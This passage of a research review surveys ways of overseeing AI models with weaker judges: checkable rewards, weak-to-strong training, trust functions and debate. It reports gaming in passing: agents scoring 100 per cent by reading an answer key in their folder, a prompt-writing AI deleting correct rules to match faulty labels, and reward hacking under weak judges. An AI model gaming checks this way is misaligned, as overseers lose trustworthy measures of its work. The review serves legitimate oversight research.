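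Checkable rewards can also fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that rewarding only the final answer also reinforces lucky guesses and invented reasoning. The checking program may also have faults. Wahi describes an early system that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then made no sense, and the scoring program silently gave everything a 3 out of 5. A 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken version as the best. In another case, agents scored 100 per cent after finding the answer key in their working folder, compared with 68 per cent without access to it.

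For everything else, a developer could use the AI judge for routine cases and send doubtful ones to experts. Suppose a judge gives 100,000 verdicts, of which 10,000 are wrong. Its confidence is low for 5,000 verdicts, including 2,000 of the wrong ones. Experts would need about 830 hours to review those 5,000 at ten minutes each, and the other 8,000 wrong verdicts would be used in training without review.

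Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Reviewing 500 of them would take about 83 hours and find around 42 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the judge's error rate on confident verdicts at roughly 8 per cent, give or take two or three points, and perhaps enough to notice a pattern in the errors. The developer would then know not to trust the judge's confidence, though the mistakes in the unreviewed verdicts would remain. The scheme fails if the experts can't settle the cases either.

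Human labels can also do damage when something goes wrong after people write them. In Wahi's compliance work, a bug in the software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked some unlawful clauses as acceptable. The agent's answers kept conflicting with these labels, so the prompt-writing AI removed the agent's correct rules about tax clauses to make the answers match.

Finally, developers need test questions with new human labels that are never used in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, an outside test revealed the weak judge's failure while the reward was still rising. The test has to be large. Distinguishing a policy that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 77 per cent takes nearly 3,000 labelled answers from each, if the samples are independent. Results on small sets can be very misleading. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched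 the ratings 80 per cent of the time, but it matched them only 52 per cent of the time on the full set of 54. The labels also have to be renewed because annotations of older models' answers go out of date as models improve, as Wang and colleagues point out when arguing for synthetic data.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could take that as a signal to stop training. However, the measure only tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric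 itself.

A human-written test can miss the same thing. HealthBench scores kept rising in the run with the stronger judge, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without rubrics. Three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to things an answer should include. A developer would need some labels from experts who judge whole answers without a checklist, which takes longer and produces more disagreement.

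## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's labels

Weak-to-strong training can still work despite a ceiling on the judge's competence if the stronger model learns the pattern behind most of the labels instead of copying them all, including the mistakes.

### The experiment and its score

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced this method to study how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Broadly superhuman models did not exist in 2023, so a small model stood in for the human supervisor.

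1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for what the larger model can do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor),

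where each term is an accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test right, the strong ceiling is 80 per cent, and the student gets 75 per cent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60 per cent right, for a PGR of zero.

A high PGR can reflect what the student could already do rather than what it learned from the supervisor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a supervisor that answered 52.6 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly. Their student, Qwen3-8B, reached 85.2 per cent when trained on true labels, but it had already scored 77.3 per cent before training, which alone gives a PGR of 0.76. They therefore report gains over the untrained student, a harder test of what the labels contributed.

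### What the students recovered

The OpenAI researchers used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pre-trained. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

On 22 text-classification datasets, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. The results were worst for reward modelling, where the models predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap there, and almost never more than 20. In the example above, a PGR of 10 per cent would leave the student at 62 per cent accuracy. Since a reward model is a kind of judge, this result is the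 most relevant to oversight.

Some changes to the training helped. On the text datasets, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. For chess, they used models of intermediate size as stepping stones, each labelling examples for the next. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred, and PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point where the student performed best, PGR reached 30 to 40 per cent, but finding that point required the true labels.

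Stopping early helps because the student gradually learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The researchers would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Yet larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to do so.

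The researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy against them. Liu and colleagues found that judges with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies, so even a high PGR wouldn't show that a reward model can withstand having a policy trained against it.

### Why a student can be better than its labels

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the gain to how far the student disagrees with its supervisor. They prove that, under certain conditions,

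student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The errors are average squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels it learned from. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will be more accurate than its supervisor.

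The proof treats training as a search for the function nearest to the labels among those the student can learn. This set of functions has to be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members, and it has to contain the truth or something very close. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the nearest function in the set is then closer to the truth than the labels were. Training only the last layer of a network gives a convex set, but training all its weights generally doesn't. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student blend several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

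A student may disagree with its labels where the labels are right, so disagreement isn't a good sign in itself. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for a simple type of student. The student's gain equals the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent, minus the part of the truth that it can't represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when it can represent the supervisors' largest error, because it then learns that error.

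This seems to count against very capable students, which can represent almost anything, including their supervisor's mistakes. Limited training data probably protects them in practice, as does pre-training, which has made the true pattern easier to learn than the mistakes.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how such a pattern can correct wrong labels. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, and then does no better than the rule. They instead trained a student on numerical summaries of the text that are similar for paraphrases.

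Suppose a reviewer writes that a horrible week ended with a wonderful film. The rule labels this review negative, but it correctly labels other reviews that mean much the same and contain "incredible". If the student treats similar reviews alike, it can't fit the wrong label without getting those other reviews wrong too, so it does better to ignore that label.

The correction worked for negative reviews, where the rule was wrong 11 per cent of the time and the student at most 4 per cent across five training runs. It failed for positive reviews, where the rule was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student 35 per cent in its worst run. Wrongly labelled positive reviews also had weaker links to correctly labelled ones. On reviews the rule hadn't labelled, the student's error rate in its worst run was 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones, compared with 50 per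 cent for guessing.

That last result helps when a judge declines cases it can't label reliably, since a student can learn to handle some of them. But the proofs assume that the labels in each class are right more than half the time, that the student treats most neighbouring examples alike, and that there are enough links between well-labelled and badly labelled examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces these links to overlap examples, which contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. A judge under a solve-rate ceiling may not supply enough overlap examples. If it mislabels hard tasks as a group, the nearest neighbours of a mislabelled task are probably also hard tasks with wrong labels.

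### When the judge and the student are closely related

A self-taught judge usually comes from the same model as its student, or a similar one. Suppose the student can answer 70 of 100 questions and the judge can answer 60. If the student can already answer all 60 of those, the judge's labels contain no correct answers that are new to it. If the student can answer only 45 of them, the labels contain 15 new correct answers.

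Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how much such overlap matters. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity, CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right and always choose one option with certainty. By chance they would agree on about 65 per cent of questions. If they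 are both right on 75 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15, they agree on 90, and CAPA is about 0.71. A CAPA of zero would mean no more agreement than chance.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to resemble good judges more. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51. Excluding a model from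 judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias, and a policy trained on such a judge's verdicts could increase its reward just by becoming more like the judge.

They then ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 text tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so the raw figure greatly overstates the effect of similarity alone.

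| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |
| Either the supervisor or the true-label student is right | 89.2 |

The last row means that the strong ceiling isn't a true upper limit, because the supervisor knows some things that the student doesn't learn even from true labels. To see whether students picked up this knowledge from weak labels, Goel and colleagues looked at the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. The student trained on weak labels answered 42 per cent of these correctly, though part of that may be luck, since a second training run on true labels would presumably also get some of them right. It scored 72 per cent on the questions that the true-label student got right and the supervisor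 got wrong. Bringing out what the student already knew therefore seems to have mattered more than passing on new knowledge, but both contributed.

Supervision by a closely related model can still be useful. In experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, training Qwen3-0.6B on its own answers raised its accuracy from 52.6 to 59.2 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent when it trained on true labels. The training probably taught this base model how to use what it had already learned, perhaps including how to handle multiple-choice questions, since its own answers can't have taught it new facts.

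A judge can also supply too many labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that, in linear regression, a student of the same type as its teacher outperforms it only if the number of labels falls within a middle range. With too few labels, the student learns too little, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. The type of error also matters, as with the random and systematic errors discussed earlier. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines how fast error falls as training data grows. In its simplified model of a neural network, a student can always improve on a poorly tuned teacher's rate if chance variation causes most of the teacher's error. If bias causes most of it, the student can do so only in some settings, and never if the teacher's tuning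 was already optimal.

Using several judges would help if their mistakes differed. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that making models less similar would improve supervision. But if the trend has continued, using a judge from another company will help less as models improve.

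Shared mistakes are also very hard to detect from the judges' verdicts. Li and Cai prove that disagreement between supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. They construct two situations with identical supervisors, labels and resulting students. In one situation, the student trained on one supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. Only true labels can show which situation a developer is in. The number of true labels needed depends on the number of supervisors and how their students differ, not on the student's size. A developer might therefore need fairly few, although a self-taught judge working alone has none.

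OpenAI's weak supervisors and those of Goel and colleagues learned each task from true labels before they labelled anything for a student. A self-taught judge has only the labels it made itself, so the PGR figures from these experiments probably overstate what it could achieve.

### Weak-to-strong reward models on unfamiliar data

A developer needs a reward model to work on requests unlike those in its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), using Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion. They trained each supervisor and student on one preference dataset, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

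Students often did well on the dataset they trained on and much less well elsewhere. With ordinary weak-to-strong training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the Qwen student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. OpenAI's confidence method reached a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent on a third dataset and still transferred badly to Anthropic's data. A PGR that large is possible when the supervisor scores close to the strong ceiling. If the supervisor scores 80.0, the ceiling is 80.1 and the student scores 81.5, the student has gained only 1.5 points but the PGR is 1,500 per cent.

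Le and colleagues suspect that training a strong student model on weak labels replaces its general features with features peculiar to one dataset, so they penalised the student when its internal activations moved too far from those of the original model. For students trained on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, the penalty raised their lead over the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, in one case the Qwen student was still 2.61 points less accurate than its much smaller supervisor on unfamiliar data. A student can therefore seem to have learned a judge's standards when it has mostly learned features peculiar to one dataset.

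### Training only on labels that are probably right

If a judge could tell which of its labels were right, the student could train on those alone. To try to identify them, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the judge's activations at the end of an answer whether that answer was correct. They fitted it on labelled questions from MMLU, then used it on five other multiple-choice benchmarks without any labels from them.

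The table gives the students' accuracy across those benchmarks. OLMo2-13B learned from OLMo2-1B, which was right 43.1 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-0.6B, which was right 52.6 per cent of the time.

| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Weak labels the supervisor found most probable | 75.1 | 83.8 |
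| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 85.2 |

Selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence worked barely better than selecting them at random, but selecting them with the trust function worked almost as well as using true labels. About 98 per cent of the Qwen labels the trust function selected were right, although the supervisor got nearly half of all questions wrong. The supervisor's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its output probabilities didn't show. A judge that seems confidently wrong may therefore be correctable, at least by someone with access to its activations.

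But the trust function needs labelled data from a related source, and it worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. On harder mathematics, only 69 per cent of the labels it selected were right, and filtering also helped less. Labels from a model that solved about 4 per cent of competition problems raised Qwen3-8B's score on those problems from 18.9 per cent to 26.0 per cent without filtering and 26.6 per cent with it.

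A filter of this kind keeps mostly easy examples, so the student has to extend what it learns from them to harder ones. A solve-rate ceiling would require this of every student, because the judge would reliably label only the tasks its model can solve. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested how far such learning extends, using questions from six benchmarks divided into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped significantly less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew, for models of different families and sizes. This happened whether the test questions were harder or easier, so training only on the hardest questions doesn't solve the problem either.

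The training method affects how well skills learned on easy problems carry over to harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on problems whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total. They got better at larger problems with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to spot breaches of coding guidelines on easy cases that an automated tool can detect, then tested them on harder cases that people had collected. Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B worse on the hard cases and Llama3.2-3B slightly better. Qwen's skill carried over to the hard cases only after a further stage of training on preferences between answers.

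This complicates supervised fine-tuning on the judge's labels, the simplest form of weak-to-strong training. The labels on the easy tasks in these experiments were also mostly reliable, but a judge that couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones would mix wrong labels in with the reliable ones.

### Whether the student already knew the answer

One objection is that all these students had an unfair advantage. GPT-4's pre-training data very probably included questions much like those in the tests, with good answers written by people, so GPT-4 may have surpassed its weak supervisor only by recalling what it had read. An AI system that goes beyond human ability won't have read examples of superhuman work, and that ability may be much harder for a weak judge to draw out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges this problem and adds that future models will be very good at predicting what people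 say, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy. This second problem may arise sooner with a self-taught judge, because a student built from the same model can probably reproduce the judge's mistakes easily.

The OpenAI researchers tried to remove the first advantage by using image models that had learned from images without any labels. They trained these students on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that a weak supervisor can bring out an ability that its student never saw anybody demonstrate, but classifying images is a task people do well.

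*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the real case by using a task at which pre-trained models far surpass people. The method fine-tunes a model on self-generated labels that fit well together, with no outside supervisor. The resulting model was right 80 per cent of the time, the same as with true labels, while five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. Giving the model the human labels as examples worked less well. The human accuracy figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 test items, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

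This result answers part of the objection, because people couldn't have supplied the labels that brought out the ability. But the model could still have picked up the relevant clues from human writing, so the result doesn't show what would happen with an ability that doesn't come from human text. The method also fails when the model has no basis for guessing what its developers want. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. Without examples of the preference, the model couldn't discover the rule. Even poor labels from a weak judge can help here, by showing the student which of the many things it knows are relevant.

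### How each ceiling would affect the strategy

A solve-rate ceiling would do the most damage because the judge's mistakes would cluster on hard tasks. The student would have few similar tasks with correct labels to learn from, and learning from easier tasks helps less as the difference in difficulty grows. The damage would be much smaller if the judge, or a filter such as a trust function, could identify the tasks beyond the judge's competence. Developers could then leave out the labels for those tasks and use a training method that generalizes better from easier tasks to hard ones.

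A latent-ability ceiling matters mainly when the judge and the student start from the same model. The judge can then help the student use the ability it already has, as when Qwen3-0.6B learned from its own answers, but it can't add knowledge that the student lacks. A stronger student has latent ability of its own, and the judge's labels only have to guide the student toward using it. The judge's ceiling would then matter less than whether the student already had the ability.

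Only the relative-accuracy ceiling would leave weak-to-strong training as the main option, at least for a judge working without help. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge is of limited help in measuring a model's performance. A student can still learn from the judge's labels if they are right often enough and their mistakes are hard to learn. The 10 per cent recovered in reward modelling suggests that neither condition is easy to meet. Anthropic has since set AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods.

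## Giving a weak judge help through critique and debate

A judge that has reached the limit of its own ability may still judge better with help. Someone who can't find the flaw in a long proof may still be able to confirm it once another reader points to the faulty line. If a second model raises the right objections to an answer, a weak judge only has to check whether they hold.

### Critique, consultancy and debate

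A critique is a model's written assessment of an answer. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, though critics sometimes invent problems. In consultancy, a model gives an answer and argues for it unopposed, while in debate a second model can argue back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a form of oversight in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their version, two models defend opposite answers and a person picks the winner.

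*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a variant called proposer-critic debate. One model proposes a solution, and another, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions, so neither model has to defend a position it thinks is false. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

One of their debates was about a programming problem on trees, diagrams in which every node except the top one is attached to a parent above it. A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. Given two numbers n and s, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program that treated s as too small only when it was less than n. That threshold is wrong, and the program passed only four of ten hidden tests.

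The judge was the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. When it saw only the program, it worked through the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, found no error and accepted the solution. In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the top one. With three nodes, that total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge derived the bound itself, then made up a three-node test with s below 5, which neither debater had tried. It found that the program would return a tree with a total of 5 when it should have reported failure, and it rejected the solution. The judge was capable of every one of these steps, but it didn't try small totals until the critic mentioned them.

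### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. In each pairing, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged.

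They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for recognising right answers with the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. This prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting every answer. If 80 per cent of the answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 80 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 44.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
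|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| ARC | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better under consultancy. They consider 7.3 the safer estimate. With that estimate, debate raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 points in three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two.

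Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. These false positives matter most in training, where they reward the model for its mistakes. The next table shows false positives as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
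| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

In the first three pairings, false positives were 7.3 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy, and judges rejected no more right answers than before. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because hearing only the case for an answer makes judges more likely to accept it. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when it saw the answer alone. Debate did, however, cut the share of its verdicts that wrongly rejected a right answer from 21 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

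The false positive share of 18.5 per cent also understates how often Opus 4.5 accepted wrong answers, since only about 40 per cent of Opus 4.6's answers were wrong. If Opus 4.6 was right as often in the experiment as its solve rate suggests, Opus 4.5 accepted around 47 per cent of the wrong answers even with a critic's help, compared with 70 per cent under consultancy.

### A judge that solved one puzzle in eight

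Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the ARC puzzles. Under a strict solve-rate ceiling, it would judge those reliably and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 56 per cent. Its actual accuracy was 75.8 per cent when it saw only the answer and 91.7 per cent with debate.

Elasky and colleagues don't report Flash's accuracy separately for the puzzles it could and couldn't solve, but the totals set a lower limit. Even if Flash correctly judged every puzzle it could solve, it must have been right on at least 72 per cent of the puzzles it couldn't solve without the critic's help, and at least 90 per cent with it. Accepting every answer in that second group would have been right only about 57 per cent of the time, assuming that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved everything Flash did. The solve-rate ceiling therefore fails on these puzzles even without the critic, and the critic widens the gap a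 lot.

A weak judge is probably easier to help on ARC puzzles than on most tasks. The judge can test a proposed rule against the example grids cell by cell, which is far less work than discovering the rule. It can't test a claim about the cause of an experimental result this way.

The five judges also exceeded the relative-accuracy ceiling. When they saw only the answer, they were right more often than the stronger model solved the tasks, although Opus 4.5 was only narrowly so (63 per cent against 60.5). Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many true labels a judge can save therefore doesn't apply to them. None of the five was self-taught, so the results can't show whether self-training would have produced judges as good.

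### What a critic needs to offer

All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the tasks, but checked answers correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time. The debaters in the two pairings where debate failed had this advantage too, so it can't explain why debate worked in some pairings and not others.

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions that separate the pairings in which the judge benefited from those in which it did not. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims for itself. The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done this. The three judges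 that benefited had done so in at least 91 per cent of their correct debate verdicts. gpt-oss-20B did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31 per cent in debates, where it tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

In one debate, gpt-oss-20B had to judge a short program that should print 1 when its input is 0 but prints 4. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly said the program printed 0. The judge then wrote a table of test cases and claimed, in the row for 0, that the program had a special rule for printing 1, which it did not. The judge accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence. It would have found the error if it had worked through four lines of code using the input the critic pointed to.

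Telling a judge to check harder doesn't reliably fix this. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer and work through a test of their own, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs. It rejected one correct program that both debaters had endorsed, claiming that a line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line above it prevents that. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 under consultancy by 8 points but lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because gpt-oss-20B produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

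The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these results don't show whether checking would have helped there. It might have made no difference without a better critic to learn from. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that simply copied the critic's opinion would have scored about as well.

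The judge still needs to check the critique. The critic in these experiments was the same model as the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone. But a developer who used this method to supervise a possibly deceptive system would be relying on that same system for the critique, and if the judge copied the critic, the system would be grading itself.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the pairings differed in general capability as well as in the gap between critic and judge. They measured only the accuracy of verdicts and didn't train a model on them. They also leave open whether any of their findings carry over to tasks that a program can't check. The results also depend on the labels. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, they found a false positive rate of 90 per cent with debate and 30 per cent when judges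 saw only the answer. They traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and later found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

### Whether longer debates help

In the successful pairings, rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Judges who read only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the ARC puzzles with the Gemini models, using only the opening position cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for a full debate.

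Training may be different, because a model can change what it writes in response to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with one speaker, with an added opponent, and with an opponent and a reply. When the judge was weak, each added speech kept its verdicts accurate for longer and made the trained model more accurate. Training with a weak judge and a reply produced a model nearly as accurate as training with a stronger judge and no reply. Even if rebuttals rarely change verdicts today, they might still discourage the model from learning to write arguments whose flaws a rebuttal would expose.

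### When a judge does no better than deferring

Earlier experiments mostly found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and debate beat consultancy because the debaters quoted the relevant passages. The advantage weakened when the judge could read the story too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, among other subjects. When the judge could see all the material, debate did little better than consultancy and sometimes worse than having the judge answer directly. These earlier experiments used much older models than the 2026 experiments and gave debaters less freedom to choose their positions, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

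A stricter test than beating consultancy is whether the judge does better than it would by always trusting the model that helps it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people, who answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed, then discussed the question with a language model, then answered again. They knew the model was usually right but not always. It had chosen the right answer to exactly three of each participant's four questions.

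After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 75 per cent if they had always accepted its original answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a likely cause. People who expect a model to be right may read its explanations less critically.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is close to a one-round debate. Reading them made participants more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But their overall score of 73 per cent was not a reliable improvement on the other group's 69 per cent, and their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. *Humans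 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about people than about weak AI judges.

If judges are bad at settling arguments, another option is to have the stronger models settle them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. The models looked for the specific point of disagreement and discussed it for up to five rounds, and each could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker model then read the discussion and chose the final answer.

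| Method | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2 |
| Each model argues separately | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Always choosing the better of the two models | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But on every question exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge could have scored 50 per cent by picking between them at random. On average, the debates therefore gave the judges nothing beyond a choice of two answers. A judge that always sided with the more accurate model, either Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2, would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution (last row). A developer might not know which model is more accurate on such questions, but could probably find out from a small labelled sample.

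The judge did very little in this method. When the two models reached agreement, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so when they agreed on a wrong answer, it nearly always accepted that too. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and say that a dishonest one would undermine the method.

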